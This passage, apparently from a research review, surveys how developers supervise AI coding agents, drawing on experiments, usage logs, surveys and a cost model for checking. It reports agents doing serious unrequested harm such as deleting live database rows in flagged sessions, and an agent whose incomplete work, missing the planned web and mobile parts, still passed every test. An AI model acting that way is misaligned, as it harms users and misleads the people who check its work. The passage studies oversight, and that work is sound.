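Bainbridge warned that supervisors of automated work lose the knowledge they need, but they may also never acquire it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this second possibility in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study done through a research programme at Anthropic. They gave 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with it. Half of the developers, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write the full solution to both tasks. Everyone then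 took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer most needs. People without the assistant ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the other group, and had to resolve them on their own. Shen and Tamkin think this extra practice explains the gap. Their explanation is plausible, but they had not planned in advance to compare types of question.

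Scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the users into six groups.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
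| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

People who asked the assistant about concepts scored close to the average of those without it. But these groups are tiny. Their members also chose how to use the assistant, so someone who asks good questions might have scored well in any group.

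The type of use also mattered in other trials, but their overall results conflict. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Those who used it to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it generate text lost their gains when they could no longer use it. In another set of trials with 1,222 people, assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

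The Trio experiment lasted about an hour, and participants took the quiz right after the tasks. The experiment doesn't show how much people would have known after months of working with the library, or whether a lower quiz score leads a reviewer to miss more faults in an agent's patch. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents require even less participation. If they are right, a developer who has an agent write her first payment integration should not expect to review the second one well. She could reduce the problem by asking the agent to explain the code and fixing a few of its errors herself.

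### Checks that could not reveal the fault

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues had participants supervise a coding agent on six short Python tasks. In each of two rounds, the agent produced one correct solution, one faulty solution that failed the supplied checks, and one that passed them despite a silent fault. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the silent fault in 28 of the 71 attempts with usable results (39%). In 79% of the attempts where the fault remained, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

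The researchers traced how far people got towards finding the silent fault.

| Stage reached | Attempts out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the fault | 35 |
| Recognized the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults in other ways. The largest drop was between the first two rows, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for. In one task, which resembled the billing job, the agent had to add up a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the example nor testing a cancelled charge would expose this fault, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

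Much of the difficulty in catching these faults was thinking of a test that would expose them. Competing tasks and rare faults, the usual explanations in older experiments, don't explain why participants missed them. Participants had one task at a time, and two thirds of the agent's solutions were faulty. Half of the faulty solutions failed silently.

Participants who rated themselves beginners in Python fixed 17% of silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with coding agents made no detectable difference, so for a task like this, knowing the language probably helps more than being used to the tool. As in automation research, expertise did not fully protect people. The advanced programmers still missed more than two faults in five, although there were only seven of them.

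In other respects, the participants behaved much like operators in older experiments. After the first round, they saw the results for their first three solutions. In the second round, they fixed 51% of silent faults, up from 28%, though their confidence hardly changed. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks produced evidence of a fault, and they interpreted that evidence correctly more often. This resembles the finding that trainees who had seen a diagnostic aid make mistakes later checked it more thoroughly. Everyone received the feedback, so practice alone might explain the improvement.

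A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct solution came in between. In the simulated juice plant, by contrast, a fault reduced operators' trust for several trials. The one-in-11 figure comes from only six people, so the difference in how long the effects lasted may not be real. If it is, developers cannot rely on seeing one bad patch to keep them careful a week later.

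The tasks were short and had no real consequences, and one participant described them as low-stakes and not worth much effort. The result also depended heavily on the fault. People fixed the refund error in 75% of attempts, but the silent fault in another task in only 8%. The overall rate of 39% is therefore not an estimate of how many silent faults developers catch at work.

### Making faults easier to see

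If people skip useful checks because checking takes effort, tools that make it easier should help. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, built a Python editor that shows a program's values next to each line and updates them as the user edits. Seventeen people, mostly students, chose among five AI-written solutions to each of two problems. Eight had the live values, while the other nine could run the code and print values themselves.

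All six failures to judge the code correctly occurred in the group without live values. In three, the person accepted a wrong solution to a problem about finding the most common pair of letters. The solution was supposed to settle ties alphabetically and did not. One of these people had not run the code. Another had relied partly on a comment that described the alphabetical rule, although the code below it did something else. In the other three failures, people tried to inspect values but ran out of time before reaching a judgement.

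The difference between the groups was not statistically significant on either problem. Five of the nine people without live values failed at least once and none of the eight with them did, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. Nobody planned that comparison in advance, so it adds only weak support. The direction of the difference fits the simple model of sensible checking, in which halving the effort of a check halves the share of failures that the best policy misses. It suggests that some under-checking happens because checking takes effort, and that better tools could reduce it without making anyone more vigilant. But live values show only what the code does with the inputs someone has chosen, so in the refund task they would have helped only a person who thought of entering a refund.

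Another approach is to direct the reader to the doubtful parts of the code. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 30 programmers, who corrected AI-written code under three conditions. The code had no highlights in the first condition. In the second, the editor highlighted the pieces the model had been least likely to generate, and in the third, it highlighted the pieces programmers were most likely to change.

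Highlighting the code that people were likely to change made them faster and their edits more targeted, but highlighting the code the model was uncertain about did not help. A model can be uncertain about a function's name because many names would work, and confident about a wrong number because it looks plausible. This agrees with the evidence that an agent's stated confidence is a poor guide to which parts of its work to check.

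The successful highlights are hard to reproduce, however. To make them, Vasconcelos and colleagues had nine other programmers correct the same code and recorded what they changed. A developer with a new patch has no such record, although a company might be able to train a similar predictor on its users' past edits. Every piece of code in the experiment also contained errors, so participants had good reason to keep looking. In everyday work, people might start to read only the highlighted lines, which would be a new form of automation bias that this experiment did not test for.

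### Reviewing the plan before the code

The tools above help people check existing code. Felder, Cena and Chen (*WAYPOINT*, 2026) tried to improve an earlier step, the developer's review of the agent's plan. Their tool, Waypoint, has the agent list its assumptions and the evidence for each, explain its main decisions, and state how it will test each phase of the work. The developer can reject an assumption or comment on a particular passage, and the agent then revises the plan.

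Sixteen people with software experience each planned two features for a bookmark manager whose code they did not know, one with Waypoint and one with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. They made 83 separate requests and comments with Waypoint, versus 54 with plan mode. They asked for tests or other evidence 20 times versus six, and corrected or added required behaviour 15 times versus seven. Reviewing and revising the plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 with plan mode, including the time the agent spent on revisions.

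Participants also trusted Waypoint more than the ordinary plan mode (3.8 versus 3.3 out of five) and were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan unsupervised. But they did not score significantly better on a quiz about the code and the plan. Higher trust without a clear gain in understanding is concerning, though with only three questions and 16 participants, the quiz could have missed a real improvement.

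In this case, some of the added trust may have been justified. The researchers had agents carry out all 32 plans without human involvement, then checked whether the code included what participants had asked for. Agents followed 31 of 33 requests in the Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 in the ordinary ones. But the two sets of requests differed, and participants gave their ratings before any of this code existed.

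The experiment could not establish whether better plan review leads to better software. All 32 implementations passed the researchers' tests, and so did 16 that agents produced without a plan. The tests were evidently too easy to reveal differences in quality. One implementation from an ordinary plan passed every test even though the agent had stopped after writing the server code and left out the planned web and mobile parts.

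Felder and colleagues also did not plant mistakes in the plans, so their results show that people comment more with Waypoint, but not that they catch more errors. In the billing case, a plan to correct the invoice page would rest on the assumption that the service charges the card correctly. Waypoint would be useful if it led the agent to state that assumption and the developer to question it. A stronger test would put false assumptions like this one into some plans and count how many reviewers reject them.

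## What usage logs and surveys show about approval and checking

Outside experiments, researchers can record what users approve, reject and interrupt, and ask them how they check an agent's work. But they rarely know which approvals were mistakes, because they can't plant dangerous commands in people's real projects.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a February analysis of usage logs, shows that as people gain experience with Claude Code, they more often let it act without manual approval and also interrupt it more often. Users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. People with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while experienced users interrupted about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent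 starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action, so they can refuse a bad one and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In the billing case, a new user could refuse the edit to the invoice page when the agent asked to make it, but an experienced user would have to notice that the agent was working on the wrong file and stop it.

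The same figures could also mean that people check less. With automatic approval, users no longer approve each action in a session, and even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interruption. The Decoder, a news site, concluded that experienced users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more. Anthropic found a similar pattern among customers who build their own agents on its models. It estimated that a person was involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, perhaps because approving every step is impractical in a long job.

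Users can also interrupt an agent without monitoring it carefully. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common cause, at 32%, was that the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can often notice without reading any code. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

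Part of the rise in automatic approval may have little to do with trust. At the time, Claude Code required approval for each action by default, so new users started with manual approval whether or not they wanted it. The most experienced users were also unusual. The analysis covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Some of these users may have approved actions freely from the start.

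More detailed logs could help separate these explanations. If people replace approval with monitoring, the same person should interrupt more often on tasks of similar difficulty after turning on automatic approval. Researchers would also need to know how many mistakes users miss, so they could take runs in which the agent's work later proved wrong and count how often the user caught the mistake before the code went live. If experienced users caught as large a share as beginners, automatic approval would have caused them to miss few extra mistakes. The count should include mistakes that users caught after the run, because someone who never interrupts but always tests the finished change would otherwise look careless.

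Without such data, the logs show that experienced users still supervise the agent, but not whether they catch as many mistakes as they would by approving each step. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The researchers suggest testing whether people who supervise this way read approval requests less closely. This kind of supervision involves watching for an occasional failure, which participants in the gauge experiments did badly when they had other work to do.

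The agent starts some of the supervision by asking for clarification. Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions help when a request is vague, but an agent that confidently misreads the billing complaint won't ask about it.

### Whether users give agents too little freedom

Anthropic argues that users grant less autonomy than models could handle, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". One piece of evidence is that the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose steadily, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users could have let earlier models run for longer. From August to December, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks also doubled, while the average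 number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

These findings are compatible with an overhang but don't measure one. Employees would also intervene less if the agent made fewer mistakes. The longest turns may have grown because people attempted bigger jobs or because the product improved, and they shortened somewhat after mid-January. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, so most requests need little autonomy.

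Anthropic also compares its longest turns, which last about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. It warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. The real difference is probably much smaller than it looks, because the first figure measures the agent's time and the second a person's. An agent that worked seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in 43 minutes. An even chance of success is also a weak reason to leave an agent alone. At OpenAI, agents completed fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks without intervention as late as October 2026, so many users probably had good reason to stay involved.

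### What a 97% approval rate means

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, and suggested that many were clicking through by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, because most prompts are for safe, routine commands that a careful person would also approve.

An approval rate doesn't show what share of dangerous commands a user refuses. Suppose ten out of 10,000 prompts are dangerous. One developer reads every prompt and refuses all ten, along with 290 harmless commands she considers unnecessary. Another refuses 300 prompts at random and has a 74% chance of approving all ten dangerous ones. Both approve 97% of prompts. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers measured the share of dangerous commands they refused, but only in a test environment.

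People's settings are better evidence of how much they want to check. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. A rule that always lets the agent run the tests is sensible, but many of these rules cover any Python or JavaScript program, which in practice allows almost anything, including commands nobody has seen yet. At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission prompts altogether or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off. The 97% figure leaves out actions that ran without a prompt, so people look at a smaller share of an agent's actions than it might suggest.

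Some evidence suggests that manual approval lets harmful actions through in real work. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged for review. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, the agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. The share was 2.4% in sessions where an automated check reviewed the actions instead. Both figures cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk across all sessions. Users also chose how to supervise, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

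Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan appears once, before the work starts, and covers questions that a developer can often answer, such as whether the fault is likely to be on the invoice page. A permission prompt may show a long command in the middle of a job, after dozens of others that were fine.

The contrast doesn't prove that people review plans well or prompts badly. A plan contains many decisions, so developers have more to object to, and they may reject it only to change one detail. People often choose plan mode because they want to review the approach. And if half of all plans were seriously flawed, rejecting 39% would still let some flawed plans through. Still, the figures fit what developers told Wu and colleagues about when they want an agent to stop and ask. About two thirds wanted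 it to ask before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. An agent that asked only at those points would interrupt less often, and each question would be more worth reading.

### What developers say about trust

The question-and-answer site Stack Overflow runs a large annual survey of programmers. The share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025 (Stack Overflow, *A look back before we look forward*, 2026). But only 29% said in 2025 that they trusted the tools' accuracy, down from 40% in earlier surveys (Jeffrey, *Software developers use AI more than ever, but trust it less*). If the same people answered both questions, at least half of all respondents used AI tools without saying that they trusted their accuracy. According to ADTmag (2026), respondents' persistent complaint is output that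 looks plausible and compiles but still wastes time.

For 2026, Stack Overflow changed the question about trust. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) gives the following answers from 14,304 people.

| Trust in the output of AI tools or agents at work | Share |
|---|---|
| When the person can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
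| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or doesn't use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the answers that express some trust and reports an increase from 31% in 2025 to more than 87% in 2026. The comparison is misleading because the earlier figure was for trust in the tools' accuracy, while the new answers let people state conditions. Someone who distrusted the tools in 2025 could, without changing her mind, say in 2026 that she trusts them when she can easily verify the output. Trust may well have risen, since the tools improved and 62% of respondents now view them favourably, but these two surveys can't show by how much.

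The sample isn't random either. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents choose to take part and that Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Programmers who now ask an AI tool all their questions may have stopped visiting the site, so the survey could understate trust.

*Managing AI dependency* (Harlan, Ly and Tsai, 2026) draws on another survey, by DORA, Google's research programme on software development. About 90% of technology professionals used AI, 80% said it made them more productive, and 30% had little or no trust in the code it wrote. If these percentages describe the same group, at least one in five used AI despite having little or no trust in its code.

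### Relying on a tool without trusting it

One explanation for this combination is that people answer a question about trust with an overall judgement, but decide whether to use a tool one job at a time. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of people who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know well, and 61% use it for debugging. Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. They seem to rely on AI mostly where they can judge the result and a mistake does limited damage, although part of the difference may be because fewer respondents run live systems.

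Checking can also replace trust. Suppose the developer expects three in ten of an agent's billing fixes to be wrong. She could reasonably say she doesn't trust them and still request one if she can expose a wrong fix in a minute by switching a test customer's plan. For people who gave the most common answer in the 2026 survey, trust depends on having such a check, but their answer doesn't show whether they run it.

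People also rely on code they doubt because the alternatives take longer. Half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who agreed more strongly also tended to feel more pressure to keep up with other people. One respondent said that AI created more work than it saved, but that developers were under heavy pressure to use it.

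In this survey, 70% of developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Awareness probably doesn't cause carelessness, and something the survey did not measure, such as workload, could explain both. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action.

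Bappy and colleagues saw a similar gap between knowledge and behaviour when they watched engineers work with an agent. None of the engineers mentioned security in their first request, even those who had just described the relevant dangers in an interview. Some considered security later, while reviewing the code, but had to balance it against time pressure.

### How people say they check

Most researchers who program check AI-written code informally and on their own, according to 527 accounts that O'Brien and colleagues collected in summer 2025. In 52.8% of the accounts, the person ran the code. Other common checks were looking at the output, reading the code and inspecting a graph. Automated tests appeared in only 3% of accounts, and review by another person in 2%. Experienced programmers used much the same checks as less experienced ones.

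Running code often doesn't expose a silent failure, especially in science, where people often write programs to find answers nobody knows yet and so may not recognize a wrong result.

These percentages probably understate how much people check. Each person described one remembered task in their own words and could easily have left something out. O'Brien and colleagues also counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the account clearly referred to automated tests. When Wu and colleagues asked agent users how they reviewed code, they most often said they compared the output with the requirements (63%) or inspected the diff (56%), while 38% relied on automated tests, 21% on another developer and 12% on another AI tool. More than half of these agent users were software developers by occupation, so the two surveys probably differ in who answered as well as in how the researchers asked.

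The researchers' confidence in their checking was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task than to which checks they reported, which had no reliable relationship with it. A colleague who says she is sure about a result may therefore be expressing her opinion of the tool more than describing how she tested the result.

Developers who check code carefully don't always check an agent's actions carefully. Wu and colleagues found that, among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all respondents, 21% often let agents read passwords or other sensitive files without close review, and 36% often let them use the internet or outside services without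 it. Some of these approvals are reasonable, because a familiar command may need only a glance.

### What would make developers grant more autonomy

Each person seems to have a usual level of freedom they give an agent, whatever the work. When Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate the autonomy they granted in 11 activities, differences between people explained 27.6% of the variation and differences between activities explained 2.1%. The remaining 70% could include measurement error and individual adjustments, such as one person trusting an agent with tests and another with documentation. Developers were somewhat more cautious about security work than about testing, but the difference was smaller than one might expect given the stakes.

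The researchers also asked what would make developers willing to grant more autonomy, and sorted the 175 usable answers into four categories. An answer could belong to more than one.

| What developers wanted | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Reliable work that fits the project | 66% |
| A view of what the agent is doing and why | 35% |
| Limits on what the agent can access or change | 34% |
| A way to undo mistakes or contain the damage | 19% |

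In total, 59% of the answers were requests for something other than reliability. In the billing case, a limit could keep the agent away from the live payment account, and a log could record that it had tried to issue a refund. These measures help even when the agent misunderstands the job, so they are useful to a developer who can't predict when that will happen. Undoing mistakes helps in fewer cases because some actions, such as refunds, can't be undone.

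Developers already do only some of what they ask for. In the same survey, 53% said they restricted what agents could access, but only 20% said they logged or audited agents' actions.

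## What checking costs and when delegation pays

A simple model can compare the time a check takes with the losses it prevents. It needs five quantities, with times and losses all measured in hours of work:

- *p* is the agent's success rate on this kind of job.
- *v* is the time a check takes.
- *d* is the chance that the check finds a failure, if there is one.
- *r* is the time it takes to repair a failure that the check has found.
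- *L* is the loss from a failure that the check misses.

Without a check, failures cost (1 − *p*)*L* per job on average. With a check, the developer always spends *v*. If the work is wrong, she either finds the failure and spends *r* on it, or misses it and loses *L*. The average cost is then *v* + (1 − *p*)[*dr* + (1 − *d*)*L*], which is lower than the cost without a check when

$$(1-p) \times d \times (L-r) > v$$

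Suppose a check takes half an hour and finds 80% of failures, a repair takes two hours, and a missed failure wastes 20 hours. Checking saves time on average if the agent fails on more than 3.5% of such jobs. If a missed failure wastes 500 hours, as a bad change to card payments might, checking saves time once the failure rate exceeds 0.13%.

A check is worth much less if it misses most failures. In Anthropic's experiment, only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command. If the half-hour check caught failures at that rate, the failure rate needed to make it worth doing would rise from 3.5% to 20% when a failure loses 20 hours. Permission prompts take only seconds, so they can be worth answering even if users catch just 13.6% of failures. Answering fifty prompts at five seconds each takes about four minutes. If every failure showed up in one of those prompts, answering them would save time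 overall once the failure rate exceeded about 3%.

Failure rates this low are hard to establish. To be 95% confident that an agent fails on less than 3.5% of jobs, a developer needs about 85 successes in a row, and for 0.13% she needs about 2,400. She also has to check those jobs well enough to know they succeeded. After a few months she might have enough evidence to stop checking changes to wording, but she is unlikely ever to have enough to stop checking changes to payments.

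Users can also apply the model to decide when to stop checking a single job. If an agent fails on 10% of jobs and a check that finds 80% of failures turns up nothing, the chance that the work is wrong drops to 2.2%. If a failure would lose 20 hours, a second half-hour check of the same quality isn't worth the time. If it would lose 500 hours, the second check is worth the time, provided it can find faults that the first one missed. Rereading the same diff probably won't find them.

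### Comparing delegation with doing the work

Delegating a job also has to cost less than doing it by hand. If giving instructions takes *i* hours and the developer would need *h* hours to do the job herself, delegating with a check pays when

$$i + v + (1-p)\,[\,d r + (1-d) L\,] < h$$

If she plans to skip the check, *v* and *d* are both zero. The table shows how long a job must be to be worth delegating, assuming the same half-hour check and two-hour repair, plus 15 minutes for instructions.

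| Agent's failure rate | A missed failure costs 20 hours | A missed failure costs 500 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 1 hour 59 minutes, with a check | 23 hours, with a check |
| 10% | 1 hour 19 minutes, with a check | 11 hours, with a check |
| 1% | 27 minutes, without a check | 1 hour 46 minutes, with a check |
| 0.1% | 16 minutes, without a check | 45 minutes, without a check |

OpenAI's results for October imply a failure rate of about 22% on a 20-minute task. At that rate, the developer who could fix the billing bug in 20 minutes shouldn't delegate it if checking the agent's work takes half an hour. But she can check it in a minute by switching a test customer's plan. Suppose she needs two minutes to describe the bug and 20 minutes to fix it herself if she finds that the agent has failed. Suppose also that she loses 20 hours if she misses a failure. If her check finds 95% of failures,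 delegating takes about 20 minutes of her time on average, so she gains nothing. If it finds 99%, delegating takes about ten minutes. The time she saves on a short job depends almost entirely on how few failures she misses.

The table leaves out the developer's own mistakes, which favours doing the work by hand. If an agent fails on 10% of jobs and a check finds 80% of those failures, 2% of jobs still contain a fault. If she would also leave a fault in 2% of her own work, faults cause the same losses either way. Delegation then saves time on average for any job longer than 55 minutes, whether each fault leads to a loss of 20 hours or 500. For high-stakes work, the decision to delegate therefore depends mainly on whether more faults remain after a check than she would have introduced herself.

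### What the model leaves out

The model treats all failures as equally easy to find and equally harmful. In practice, silent failures are harder to find, and they may also do more harm because they stay in place for longer. Suppose half of an agent's failures each lose the user one hour and the check always finds them, while the other half each lose 39 hours and the check finds 60%. The average loss is still 20 hours and the average detection rate is still 80%. Averaged over all failures, the model therefore predicts a loss of four hours from those the check misses, but the actual loss is 7.8 hours.

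A check at the end of a run also can't prevent a loss during the run, such as a deleted database. In the model, backups and access limits reduce *L* instead of raising *d*.

The model leaves out false alarms and what a developer learns from checking. If she stops reading an agent's changes, her estimate of *p* goes out of date and she finds less in later checks. The model would include the saving from each skipped check but not this gradual decline.

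The formula also uses averages, so it understates how much checking a small business has reason to do. A company with thousands of jobs a month can accept a small chance of a large loss on each one, but the same loss might put a two-person company out of business.

### How people respond to the cost of checking

People seem to take the effort of checking into account, at least roughly. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

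In one experiment, people saw a suggested exit for a maze, and some also saw the suggested route highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. Among people who saw only the exit, overreliance rose as the mazes got harder, because they had to solve the maze to check the suggestion. Highlighting the route made no clear difference on small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance on the largest ones, where following a line was much easier than searching for a way out.

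Other experiments varied the effort and the reward directly. Overreliance was lower when the explanation was easier to follow than a written list of directions ("left, up, right, up") and when people earned more money for correct answers. Under the model, people should respond this way when *v* falls or *L* rises. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice, not just an unavoidable bias.

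The experiments show that people adjust their checking in the right direction, but not that they check the right amount. Checking was also unusually reliable in the mazes compared with code, because anyone who followed the highlighted route would always discover a wrong answer. A coding agent could explain the billing fix clearly without mentioning that the service charges the card twice. A record of the charges from a test purchase would work more like the highlighted route, because it would show the second charge.

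Developers describe similar trade-offs when they review agents' plans. Before building Waypoint, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners, who said they planned more carefully when a job was large, unfamiliar or sensitive. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or skipped the review. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the code later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line, which is a sensible way to divide the effort if the code review is good. Another never read more than a page of a plan, and said that reading one section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

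Even small checks add up. In 2022, Mozannar and colleagues observed 21 programmers using Copilot. On average, the programmers spent 22.4% of their session time verifying its suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code themselves. The activities that Copilot introduced, such as verifying, waiting for and editing suggestions, took 51.5% in total. The study had no comparison group without Copilot, so these figures don't show whether it saved time overall.

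Postponing a check often left work for later. Programmers went on to edit 53% of the suggestions they had accepted intending to verify them afterwards, compared with 18% of those they had verified first. The delay may not have caused the extra editing, since some of the postponed suggestions were probably incomplete. But a count of accepted suggestions would have included all of the postponed ones as successes, even those that programmers later edited.

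### METR's randomized trial of 2025

To apply the delegation condition, a developer has to estimate how long a job would take with and without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that experienced developers can get that comparison badly wrong. The trial, conducted for METR, is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of the tools, but it remains some of the best evidence about developers' estimates.

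The 16 developers worked on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. Each developer listed real issues and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each issue. They completed 246 issues, which took two hours on average, and were paid $150 an hour. When they could use AI, most worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported how long they worked on each issue, including time spent on any changes after another developer's review.

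Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. Economics experts predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts predicted 38%.

By these averages, a task that would have taken 100 minutes by hand took 119 with AI, and the developer believed it would have taken 149 by hand. The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they weren't poor at estimating in general. But they misjudged the difference AI made, perhaps because nobody does the same task both ways and can compare.

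The rules let developers ignore AI on any task, so someone who knew when it would help could have used it only then and lost almost no time. The slowdown therefore reflects the developers' choices as well as the tools. Becker and colleagues list five likely causes: over-optimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, the unreliability of the AI's output, and undocumented knowledge about the projects.

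In the model's terms, *h* was small because these developers knew their code so well, and *p* was low. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. In screen recordings, they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. At 9%, review and cleanup would take about 11 of the 119 minutes in the example. The developers also spent time on prompts and discarded attempts, but saved some by writing less code themselves.

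The researchers warned against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might well save time. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the study had only 16 developers. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a later reanalysis, assumed that the effect varies between groups as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. Under that assumption, a repeat of the study could find anything from a 55% reduction in time to a 193% increase, and the probability that AI slowed developers down was between 66% and 79%. There is stronger evidence that developers misjudged the effect, because the 20% saving they reported would be far off even if the true slowdown in the trial was only 2%.

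### Why the next trial gave an unreliable answer

METR began a similar trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero, and the one for the returning developers ran from 38% less time to 9% more.

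METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because of who took part and what they submitted. More developers than before declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more to decline. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

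Withholding a few tasks from a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up and one 20-hour task that it reduces to two hours. AI cuts the total time by almost half, from 38 hours to 20. If the developer withholds the long task, the trial shows no effect.

Other problems arose after the coin flip. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Those who ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent ran, found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Some said the finished work differed in quality or amount of documentation and tests, so a shorter time did not always mean the same work was done faster.

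Analysts can adjust for some of this, but the result then depends on their assumptions. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) starts from an overall speedup of 6% and finds effects between 5% and 25% for different tasks and developers. It estimates 20% under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect.

People report much larger gains when surveyed. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to two times as valuable. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. Respondents also estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3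 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in that trial were working more slowly with it. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but the trial is a good reason to be cautious about the survey figures.

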